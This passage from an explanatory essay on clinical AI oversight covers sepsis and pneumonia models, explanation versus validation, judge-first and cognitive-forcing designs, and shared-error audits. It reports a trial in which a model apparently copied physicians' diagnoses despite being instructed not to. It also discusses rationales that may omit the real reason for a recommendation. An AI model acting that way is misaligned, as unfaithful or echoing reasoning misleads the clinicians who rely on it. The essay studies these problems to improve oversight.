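| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site and on every measure, and showed no major differences by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond those explained by how common sepsis was in each group. But if the Michigan hospital had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. The model also can't reliably score patients in their first hour without a blood count. At Michigan, the researchers had to exclude 30% of the patients with sepsis because they met the criteria within that hour and had no count.

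That many decision trees are much harder to read than a regression. Choosing between the versions only by whether someone could follow the formula would therefore have favoured the worse one. This doesn't show that unreadable models are better, since the clinical definition and local fitting probably account for some of the improvement. According to Epic, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

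### The pneumonia model and asthma

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s study that compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks made the best predictions, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one data set, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. A less accurate method produced rules that people could read, including one that said patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia.

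The rule was true of the data. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to treat at home would have denied these patients the intensive care that had lowered their death rate.

Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals could not have exposed the danger. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of patients with asthma die after intensive care and 20% would die at home. A model that predicts 5% will match the test records, because those patients also went to intensive care, while a safer model that predicts 20% will look badly calibrated. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) makes this point about a later model with the same fault. That model was highly accurate on its test set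 but would probably have badly underestimated the risk to untreated patients with asthma.

Running the neural network silently alongside normal care wouldn't have revealed the fault, because doctors would still have sent patients with asthma to intensive care. A trial in which hospitals acted on the predictions could have revealed it, but only by sending some of these patients home. The researchers wanted to run such a trial but decided that the neural networks were too risky for it. They knew several ways to correct the asthma problem, but they worried that the networks might have learned similar patterns that nobody had found, perhaps about pregnant women. They chose logistic regression, which had also learned that asthma lowered risk but let them change the weight by hand.

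Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues took records of 14,199 patients from the same project and fitted a newer kind of interpretable model. It adds up a separate contribution from each of 46 features and from ten pairs of features:

risk score = constant + *f*(age) + *f*(asthma) + … + *f*(age, cancer) + …

A person can view each *f* as a graph. On 4,352 patients not used in training, the model reached an AUROC of 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression (0.843) and the less readable random forests (0.846).

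The asthma graph again showed a lower risk, and the researchers could delete or redraw it. In other suspicious graphs, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to protect patients, perhaps because those patients received care earlier. The readable rules from the 1990s had not covered chest pain or heart disease, so nobody noticed those patterns then, according to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. The researchers now believe the neural network had learned them too.

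Reading the graphs worked here because they were the model. The asthma graph showed the numbers that went into each patient's score, and changing the graph changed the score. A language model that had learned the same pattern might explain a low-risk prediction by citing the patient's age and normal blood pressure, without mentioning asthma, and editing that explanation would not change the model.

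Like the specialists who validate bank models, the people reading the graphs could study the whole model before anyone used it. They could also check the records when something looked odd. But they found the asthma graph strange only because it contradicted what they knew about medicine, and they could have missed a harmful pattern that matched their expectations. The graphs for lung disease and chest pain made them suspicious, and they wanted to investigate before changing anything.

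### How validation can mislead

The asthma rule gives correct predictions until someone acts on them. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) describes the same pneumonia model as good for health insurers but in need of repair before doctors use it to choose treatment. An insurer wants to know who will die under the usual care, while a doctor is deciding what the care will be. Even a large, careful test can therefore measure the wrong thing. The sepsis model's 87%, for example, included scores from after doctors had begun to act.

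The study of the second sepsis version has a milder form of this problem. Wong and colleagues counted an infection as suspected if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics. If an alert prompted a doctor to order both, that patient could count as a case of sepsis, which would make the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this, but they found that the recorded rate of sepsis stayed about the same after the hospitals switched versions, so the effect was probably small. Their definition also leaves out patients whose sepsis nobody treated, who had the most to gain from a warning, and this problem is harder to fix.

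Test cases can also differ from real patients. Developers often report how well language models do on exam questions, in which someone has already picked out the relevant facts. Jiang and colleagues describe work by Alaa and colleagues in which a leading model's success on exam questions only weakly predicted its success on real cases, and the ranking of models could even reverse between the two. Technology Networks' *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* describes another study, in which 21 models worked through standardised cases in stages. All of them reached the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when they had all the relevant information, but they did poorly at the earlier stage of listing what might be wrong.

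An average score can hide the errors that matter most. Jiang and colleagues also describe a test by Ismail and colleagues, who wrote five difficult cases and weighted each scoring item by its importance. The models satisfied 80% to 90% of the simple, low-stakes items, but only 32% to 42% of those essential for safety.

Finally, the test questions may have been in a model's training data. This could be true of MedQA, the collection of exam-style questions used in several of the experiments described earlier, because its questions and answers have been public for years. A high score might then reflect memorization, or familiarity with the usual patterns in such questions.

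In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 MedQA questions and replaced the correct option, such as "Reassurance", with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that the new option was right in 68 of the questions. The researchers gave six models both versions and asked them to reason step by step.

| Model | Original questions | Altered questions |
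|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.9% | 42.6% |

The other three models lost between 26 and 37 percentage points. Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasoned would have done equally well on both versions, because the medicine hadn't changed. But the task had changed somewhat, since choosing "None of the other answers" means rejecting every treatment or diagnosis on the list, which can be harder than recognising a good one. No doctors took the altered test, so we can't tell how much their scores would have fallen. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two models trained for reasoning, lost the least, and the tests were run in the spring of 2025, so current models may lose less still.

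Even with these reservations, Llama's 38-point drop suggests that its original score was a poor guide to how it would handle an unfamiliar question. Bedi and colleagues found this weakness in the original validation by using a better test, in which they altered the questions and counted the answers without relying on the models' written reasoning.

### The dispute over explanation in medicine

London (2019) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* that verifying the accuracy of a recommendation can matter more than explaining it. Fully justifying a recommendation would require knowing the causes at work in the patient's body, and medicine often lacks that knowledge. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it relieved pain.

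Babic and colleagues argue that the widespread enthusiasm for explainable AI in health care overstates its benefits and overlooks its drawbacks. Afolabi and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Ghassemi and colleagues, which warns that common explanation methods make a model seem to reason as people do, and that this can lead to misplaced trust. Ghassemi and colleagues would rely on thorough validation instead.

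The sepsis model supports the case for relying on validation. Administrators could read its formula, but it took an outside team with patient records to discover how badly it performed. The pneumonia model is much harder to reconcile with that case. A drug trial compares patients who receive a treatment with similar patients who don't, whereas the pneumonia records showed only what happened after doctors had chosen the treatment. A trial could have settled the matter, but the researchers thought it too dangerous to run one with a model they couldn't read. So inspecting a model may sometimes be necessary before anyone can ethically validate it.

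In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) agrees that explaining opaque models afterwards is a mistake, but concludes that developers should build interpretable ones. In *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, Hildt (2025) gives an example of the trouble with later explanations. Researchers trained three neural networks to detect Alzheimer's disease from brain scans, and each was right more than 82% of the time. A popular explanation method highlighted partly different areas of the brain for each network. The networks may have used different areas, or the explanations may have been inaccurate, and a doctor looking at the highlighted scan couldn't tell which.

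In a talk with the same title, Rudin (2020) argues that interpretable models don't seem to be less accurate for high-stakes decisions, and that developers who understand a model can find its faults and improve it. Caruana and colleagues' results support her. Their interpretable model did well on pneumonia and matched the best opaque method at predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days (both had an AUROC of about 0.783). But the simplest interpretable models can be much less accurate, as logistic regression was compared with the neural networks in the 1990s.

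For the antibiotic software, the choice of model probably depends on the data. Age, kidney function and earlier prescriptions fit in a table, so the developer could try an interpretable model before a language model. Doctors' notes are harder to handle that way. The developer would still have to validate either kind of model, because a readable model can perform poorly, as the first sepsis model did.

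Amann and colleagues defend explainability on broader grounds in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2020). They argue that explanations help a doctor decide what to do when she disagrees with the software, and that they matter for informed consent, legal responsibility and patients' autonomy. Some of these reasons would hold even if explanations never helped anyone catch an error, since a patient may deserve to know why she is taking a drug. But the explanation still has to be faithful. If the software recommended levofloxacin because of a colleague's note, a patient who is told the reason was her hospital stay hasn't learned why it recommended the drug.

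Explanations might also persuade staff to use accurate software they would otherwise ignore. Hildt describes a system in Copenhagen that monitored emergency calls and warned dispatchers of a possible cardiac arrest. On recorded calls, it detected more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers did, and sooner. But in a randomised trial, dispatchers who received its warnings did not identify significantly more cases than those who didn't. The system gave no reasons for its warnings, and Amann and colleagues have suggested that providing them could increase trust.

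That is plausible, but Hildt points out that nobody has studied why the dispatchers ignored the warnings. Poor training and frequent false alarms might also explain it. Reasons that led dispatchers to follow more correct warnings could also lead them to follow more false ones, as explanations did in several of the experiments described earlier. A trial of the dispatchers and the system together revealed the problem, so the case supports validation as well as explanation.

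*The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* argues that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate opaque one, and that this alone gives designers a reason to build it. The argument is strongest where the loss of accuracy is small. If the loss is large, a hospital would need validation results for both systems to find out whether wider use of the interpretable one makes up for its additional errors.

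Most of the recent replies, like Cinà and colleagues, reject a choice between explanation and validation. Hildt concludes that the value of an explanation varies with the tool and the setting, and that there is little evidence about its effects. *Critique of impure reason*, a review of medical language models, recommends studying how models reach their answers as well as how often they are right. It predicts that the resulting transparency will increase clinicians' trust and so improve patients' outcomes. The last step is doubtful, because greater trust helps patients only when the model's advice is sound.

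Afolabi and colleagues want faithfulness to be as central as accuracy in evaluating medical language models. Researchers have barely begun to do this. In their October 2026 review, Jiang and colleagues found only one medical study that removed a model's stated reasons to test whether they had affected its answer, and it used multiple-choice questions. Bolla and colleagues' experiment would be another, but it also used exam questions. A doctor using the antibiotic software would have to judge reasons that a model had drawn from a real patient's record, and neither experiment tested reasons of that kind.

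## Arrangements in which displayed reasoning adds to safety

A hospital that has validated the antibiotic software still has to decide what the doctor sees, when she sees it, and what she must do before prescribing. These choices can make some of the four assumptions behind inspection more reliable, for example by making faults more visible in the text or helping the doctor notice them.

### The clinician judges first

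If the doctor examines the patient with the cough and enters "doxycycline" before seeing that the software recommends levofloxacin, she has a disagreement to explain and therefore more reason to look for a fault. Entering her choice first mainly helps her notice faults. It can't make the software's rationale faithful or add a missing allergy to the screen, although she may have found the allergy herself while making her choice.

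*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (2020) reports that Green and Chen compared several ways of giving people algorithmic advice and found that people did best when they made a preliminary decision before seeing it. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested whether the order mattered with 70 US physicians and a customised version of GPT-4. The physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. One group saw the model's diagnoses and suggested next steps before answering. The other group answered first using their usual reference sources, pasted the case and their answers into the system, and could then revise their answers. The system could also show each physician a table comparing their diagnoses with the model's, with evidence for and against each one.

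Physicians who saw the model's opinion before answering scored 85% on average. Those who first answered on their own scored 75%, then 82% after seeing the model's opinion, though part of that improvement may have come from looking at the case twice. The model alone scored 87%.

The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance (confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that most affect a patient, physicians who saw the model first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). So the trial doesn't support judging first as a way to raise average scores. But the model was better than the physicians at these cases, so they gained by deferring to it. The researchers planted no errors and didn't report how often physicians followed wrong advice, so the trial can't show which order protects better against a bad recommendation. When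 physicians consulted the model second, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases and fell in 12.

The researchers had instructed the model to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers, but after reading the transcripts they suspected that it was copying the physicians. In a later analysis, they sampled 58 cases, 29 from each group, and checked whether the model's list contained all three of a physician's initial diagnoses. It did in 48% of cases when the model answered second, having seen those diagnoses, and in 3% when it answered first, without seeing them. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

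The sample covers only two of the six written cases, and the researchers hadn't planned the analysis in advance. Still, 14 cases against one is a large gap, and it fits the earlier evidence that clinicians' suggestions steer models. The problem is the same as with the colleague's note, except that here the suggestion comes from the doctor herself. If her diagnosis is wrong, the model may repeat it with a new rationale, which she will probably find reassuring. *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* (Bashkirova and Krpan, 2024) found that psychologists trusted and accepted an AI system's triage recommendations more when these matched their own judgment.

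The developer can keep the doctor's opinion from influencing the software's answer by running the software before she enters anything. Her answer and the software's should both be stored before she sees the recommendation. The instruction in the prompt evidently wasn't enough. But a model that never receives her opinion can't benefit from it. *Human AI collaboration lifts diagnostic decisions*, a HealthManagement.org article, describes a 2025 study in which physicians' input improved models' diagnoses of complex cases. The software could therefore answer once without her opinion and again with it, and label the two answers clearly. Colleagues' opinions in the record would still influence both.

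Judging first also takes time. Physicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues spent about a minute longer per case when they used the model second, or a minute and a half once the researchers excluded six participants who hadn't followed the instructions. For a doctor making twenty such decisions a day, that would be up to half an hour more.

A doctor may also keep her own answer when the software's is better. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a study in which an AI model ranked chest X-rays more accurately than 78% of 227 radiologists, yet its help didn't improve the radiologists' average accuracy because they gave its output too little weight. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 studies by Liu and colleagues, in which clinicians did better when they considered AI output alongside their own assessment than when one party handed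 over to the other. A doctor can still record her judgment first and compare the two answers afterwards.

### Making the reviewer stop and think

Judging first is a form of cognitive forcing, which uses a step such as a checklist or a delay to interrupt a quick decision and make someone think. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared three such steps with ordinary explanations. In an online experiment, they showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI, which was right 75% of the time, suggested a replacement and explained it with estimates of the carbohydrates saved and the similarity in flavour. Some participants saw this immediately. Others had to choose a replacement themselves first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see it.

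| | Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong | Found the right ingredient overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | – | 42% |
| Explanation shown immediately | 8% | 64% | 56% |
| Forcing step, then explanation | 27% | 48% | 57% |

The forcing steps more than tripled the share of people who found the right ingredient despite a wrong suggestion, though people without AI did far better. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The published averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right, and because it was usually right, this offset most of the gain. The likelihood ratio rose from roughly 1.1 to 1.4. A hospital might well accept that trade-off for decisions where following bad advice does much more harm than rejecting good advice.

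None of the three steps was clearly better than the others, so a 30-second wait may work about as well as judging first. Participants who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. A hospital that chose a design based on a satisfaction survey could therefore end up with the one that protects patients least.

The participants were lay people choosing ingredients. Other results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 participants in which three forcing steps failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Who Does What?* cites research in which forcing worsened automation bias.

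Amoei and colleagues cite a further failure, which Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues (2014) reported in *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning*. The researchers gave 145 final-year medical students a 90-minute seminar on two common biases and how to counter them, while 46 others had the time for private study. In an exam more than three weeks later, 45% of each group found an uncommon diagnosis that a more familiar one could hide. The experiment wasn't randomised and involved no AI. It also tested whether students could apply an earlier lesson, which is very different from making a doctor enter her own recommendation before the screen shows her one.

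The AI Act partly relies on people being aware of automation bias, and the experiment is evidence against doing so. *The Causes of Errors in Clinical Reasoning* (Norman et al., 2016), a review co-written by one of Sherbino's co-authors, also concludes that teaching people to recognise biases doesn't reduce errors.

In *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019) came closer to testing a step on the ward by giving medical professionals a tool to use while solving cases designed to mislead them. Monash Health's (2020) review of ways to manage cognitive bias describes what appears to be the same trial and reports no measurable effect.

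### Arguments for more than one answer

A forcing step, such as a delay before the rationale appears, doesn't change what the rationale says. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) objects that such designs still explain only the machine's choice, without giving people useful information about the alternatives. A doctor who waits 30 seconds and then reads the case for levofloxacin has learned nothing about doxycycline. The software could instead present the best case for each drug, which might reveal a fault that a one-sided rationale would omit. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, showing arguments for and against an answer produced the highest likelihood ratio, but the advantage was small enough to be due to chance.

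In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested this in a setting closer to ordinary use, with a model that people knew was usually right. They asked 192 people four questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. Each question had two possible answers, and the model was right on three of the four. Everyone guessed first. Half then read arguments the model had written for both answers, and everyone questioned the model before answering again.

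People who had read both arguments were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone was right 75% of the time. When the model was wrong, people who had read both arguments were more accurate than those who hadn't, and the researchers found no corresponding drop in accuracy when it was right. This result is promising, but it comes from an exploratory analysis. The model also didn't always defend its wrong answer. In 72 cases people answered correctly although the model had originally been wrong, and in 20 of these the model had argued for the right answer during the conversation.

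All the participants had made a judgment before talking to the model, yet the average probability they gave to its answer rose from 53% to 81% afterwards. Their first guesses were right only 55% of the time, so they had little reason to defend them. Judging first probably protects a specialist in infectious diseases better than a junior doctor who is guessing.

In the second experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 such questions over several weeks. For each question, they recorded a first guess, read GPT-4's answer and argument, which were right 75% of the time, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half the freelancers also received a list of points to investigate, written by the model. The list didn't improve final accuracy, which was 73% with it and 74% without it.

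Doing the research made people more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people became more confident whenever they found support for any claim in the argument. Readers could easily make the same mistake with the levofloxacin rationale, because its facts are easy to confirm. Ten people who did the research without any AI were also right 73% of the time, and two of them did better than all 106 participants in the main experiment. The researchers didn't randomise people into this small group, so the result is only a hint that starting from the model's answer can make a search worse.

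### Testing the doctor and the software together

These experiments disagree enough that a developer should test its own arrangement. It could assemble past patients whose laboratory cultures identified the bacterium and pair each with a recommendation, making sure some are wrong. One group of doctors would see only the recommendations, and another would also see the rationales. The developer would then count how many correct and wrong recommendations each group accepted. If doctors who see the rationales catch no more errors, the rationales aren't helping them check the recommendations as Criterion 4 assumes.

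The evaluator can learn more by varying the errors. Some rationales could contradict the chart, while others leave out an allergy. If doctors catch most of the contradictions but few of the omissions, the developer needs to show more information, and telling doctors to read more carefully won't help much. The test should also include errors the software has made, since those may be harder to catch than invented ones.

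To have a good chance of detecting an improvement from 50% of errors caught to 65%, each group would need to judge about 170 wrong recommendations, according to a standard calculation. If one recommendation in ten is wrong, each group would have to read 1,700, which is 50 each for 34 doctors. At two minutes a recommendation, the two groups would need about 113 hours in total. Making half the recommendations wrong would save most of that time, but the doctors would soon become more suspicious than they would be on the ward. Each group would also need somewhat more recommendations than this calculation gives, because judgments by the same doctor tend to be similar.

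*Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* argues that researchers should compare the accuracy and speed of physicians working with AI with those of physicians working alone. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* warns that the same assistance can help some clinicians and harm others, so an evaluator should report how much the doctors differed as well as the group average.

### Counting the errors they share

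A doctor can catch an error by disagreeing with the software only if she would have been right herself. Amoei and colleagues propose that each hospital find out how often this is so before it adopts a model. Clinicians record their diagnoses and plans for a set of cases without seeing the model's output. The hospital runs a fixed version of the model on the same information and compares both with a reference standard. The researchers illustrate the audit with invented figures for 1,000 cases:

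| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 845 | 60 | 905 |
| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 | 95 |
| Total | 925 | 75 | 1,000 |

If their errors were independent, the clinician and the model would both be wrong for 0.095 × 0.075 = 0.71% of patients, or about seven in 1,000. In the example, both are wrong for 15 in 1,000, which is 2.1 times as many. The model is wrong for 16% of the patients whom the clinician misdiagnoses and 7% of the others, so it is less reliable for the patients who most need a second opinion.

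Hard cases could produce this pattern in any pair of reviewers. Amoei and colleagues describe a classic software experiment in which 27 independently written versions of a program failed on the same tests much more often than chance would predict. They also cite a comparison on 2,133 written cases, in which the models' errors were more similar to one another than to physicians' errors. But they know of no hospital that has published the four counts for its own cases.

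The audit needs a large sample because shared errors are rare. Amoei and colleagues suggest, as an example, rejecting a model if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected from independence. In 1,000 cases, the hospital would have to distinguish the expected number, about seven, from a limit of about nine. If it requires the whole confidence interval to fall below the limit, it can approve the model only if it finds two or fewer shared errors. Even a pair with independent errors would pass just 3% of such audits. With 20,000 cases, the expected number is about 142 and the limit is about 171, and an independent pair would pass 60% of the time. If experts needed ten minutes to settle the right answer for each case, 20,000 cases would take them more than 3,300 hours.

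The suggested limit can also reject the safer model. Suppose another model is wrong in only five of the 1,000 cases, and the clinician is wrong in all five. They would share five errors instead of 15, but that would still be more than ten times the number expected if their errors were independent. A hospital would do better to limit the number of shared errors directly, especially those that could cause serious harm. Amoei and colleagues recommend a separate, stricter limit for those.

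They would have hospitals send disagreements to a second clinician who hasn't seen either answer. In their example, at least 140 of every 1,000 patients would need this second review, which is a considerable burden. They also recommend repeating the audit with clinicians using the model. The table shows 60 model errors that the clinician could catch, but after reading a persuasive rationale she may give up her own correct answer.

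### Making claims easy to check

Developers can also change the rationale so that it exposes more faults and makes them easier to find. The maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues suggested that people check more readily when checking is easier than solving the problem. The antibiotic software could link to the relevant sentence in the guideline, show the dose calculation with its inputs, and list what it looked for and didn't find.

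In a small example from the trial by Everett and colleagues, the model stated that a patient had a fever, and a physician replied that the case description didn't support this. The recorded temperature was 99.6°F, below the usual threshold of 100.4°F, and the model conceded the point. The physician could catch the error because the claim was specific and could be checked against the recorded temperature, whereas a claim that the illness "looks bacterial" couldn't be checked this way.

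The list of missing information matters because readers are bad at noticing omissions. A doctor who saw "Allergies: no entry found; two scanned letters not processed" would know to check the letters, which might record a reaction to levofloxacin. But the developer has to decide in advance which items to list, so the display won't reveal a gap that nobody anticipated. Links can also mislead readers, as CORA's citations showed.

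*AI Watchdog* describes research on data analysis in which people became better at verifying and steering results when software divided the task into steps and assumptions they could edit. The antibiotic software could similarly let the doctor change "hospital stay: 12 March" to "clinic visit" and run it again. This would correct the mistake and show her whether the entry affected the recommendation. Unchanged advice wouldn't prove that the entry was irrelevant, but she would still learn something about the software that she couldn't learn from reading its explanation.

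None of this makes the rationale faithful. The developer has to test faithfulness separately during validation, with a hint test like those described earlier, and report the result with the model version and exact method.

Developers can also measure the quality of the written reasons, as Bokov and colleagues do for second opinions on difficult published cases. They used physicians' ratings of 110 cases to calibrate a language model as a judge, then used it to score reports on 190 other cases on criteria including factual grounding, coherence and safety. Such scores could reveal that a product often invents findings, but a rationale could score well and still omit the colleague's note.

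### What regulators could require

Criterion 4 is now based on intent, but Congress or the FDA could ask for measured results instead. A developer claiming that doctors can independently review its recommendations would have to show how many planted errors doctors catch with and without the rationale. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* supports measuring physicians and AI together, and Green's proposal for government algorithms would similarly require evidence that human oversight works. The FDA now says developers may need usability testing in some cases. It could expand that advice, but a binding requirement would probably need a change to the statute.

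Defenders of the present exemption could object that this brings back the delay and expense that Congress meant to remove. A large company can recruit 68 doctors much more easily than a start-up can, and both might have to repeat the test whenever they change the model. These objections are serious for low-risk products, and a rule covering every drug-interaction checker would be hard to justify. But for a model that chooses antibiotics, it is worth spending about a hundred hours of doctors' time to learn whether the main safeguard works. Public test sets could reduce costs for small developers, if some cases stayed secret so that nobody could train on them. Developers would still need ordinary validation, because even doctors who catch most errors may miss too many if the software makes a lot of them.

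Publishing validation results would cost less, at least for developers that already have them. The results should include error rates for different groups of patients, the hospitals and dates the data came from, and the definition of a correct answer. A developer with no results would have to say so. Amoei and colleagues would similarly have hospitals demand, as a condition of purchase, evidence of how a model fails and the right to test it silently before use. Hospitals with little bargaining power may still need a public rule. Publication alone doesn't make a result reliable, as the first Epic sepsis model showed, but it gives outside researchers something to check.

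Hospitals could also monitor the software after release, including how often doctors override it. As with SCHUFA's credit scores, the override rate means little on its own. If doctors record their own choice before seeing the software's output, the hospital can later check both that choice and their final one against the laboratory culture, and count how often doctors switched from a wrong choice to a right one or the reverse. Amoei and colleagues propose regular checks of this kind on samples of cases, with named people who can pause the tool and must order a new audit after any major update. They acknowledge that this will be hardest where vendors update often. Monitoring finds errors only after patients have been exposed to them, so it is a poor reason to skip testing before release.

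Congress could spare simple products these costs by keeping the exemption for software that displays the actual logic it uses to compute its output. The exemption already works well for the version of the antibiotic software that matches patients to a guideline, and that version would qualify. So would a calculator that shows a standard dose formula. Small developers could continue to build and update such tools without a trial.

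The exemption should cover logic from an accepted clinical source but not weights that a developer has fitted to its own data, however openly it displays them. The first Epic sepsis model had a readable formula, but its weights came from patient data, and reading them didn't reveal how poorly the model performed. Hybrid products would be harder to classify. If a language model searches the doctors' notes for a recent hospital stay and passes the result to the guideline matcher, users can inspect the matching but not the search, so the developer should have to measure how often the search gets that entry wrong.
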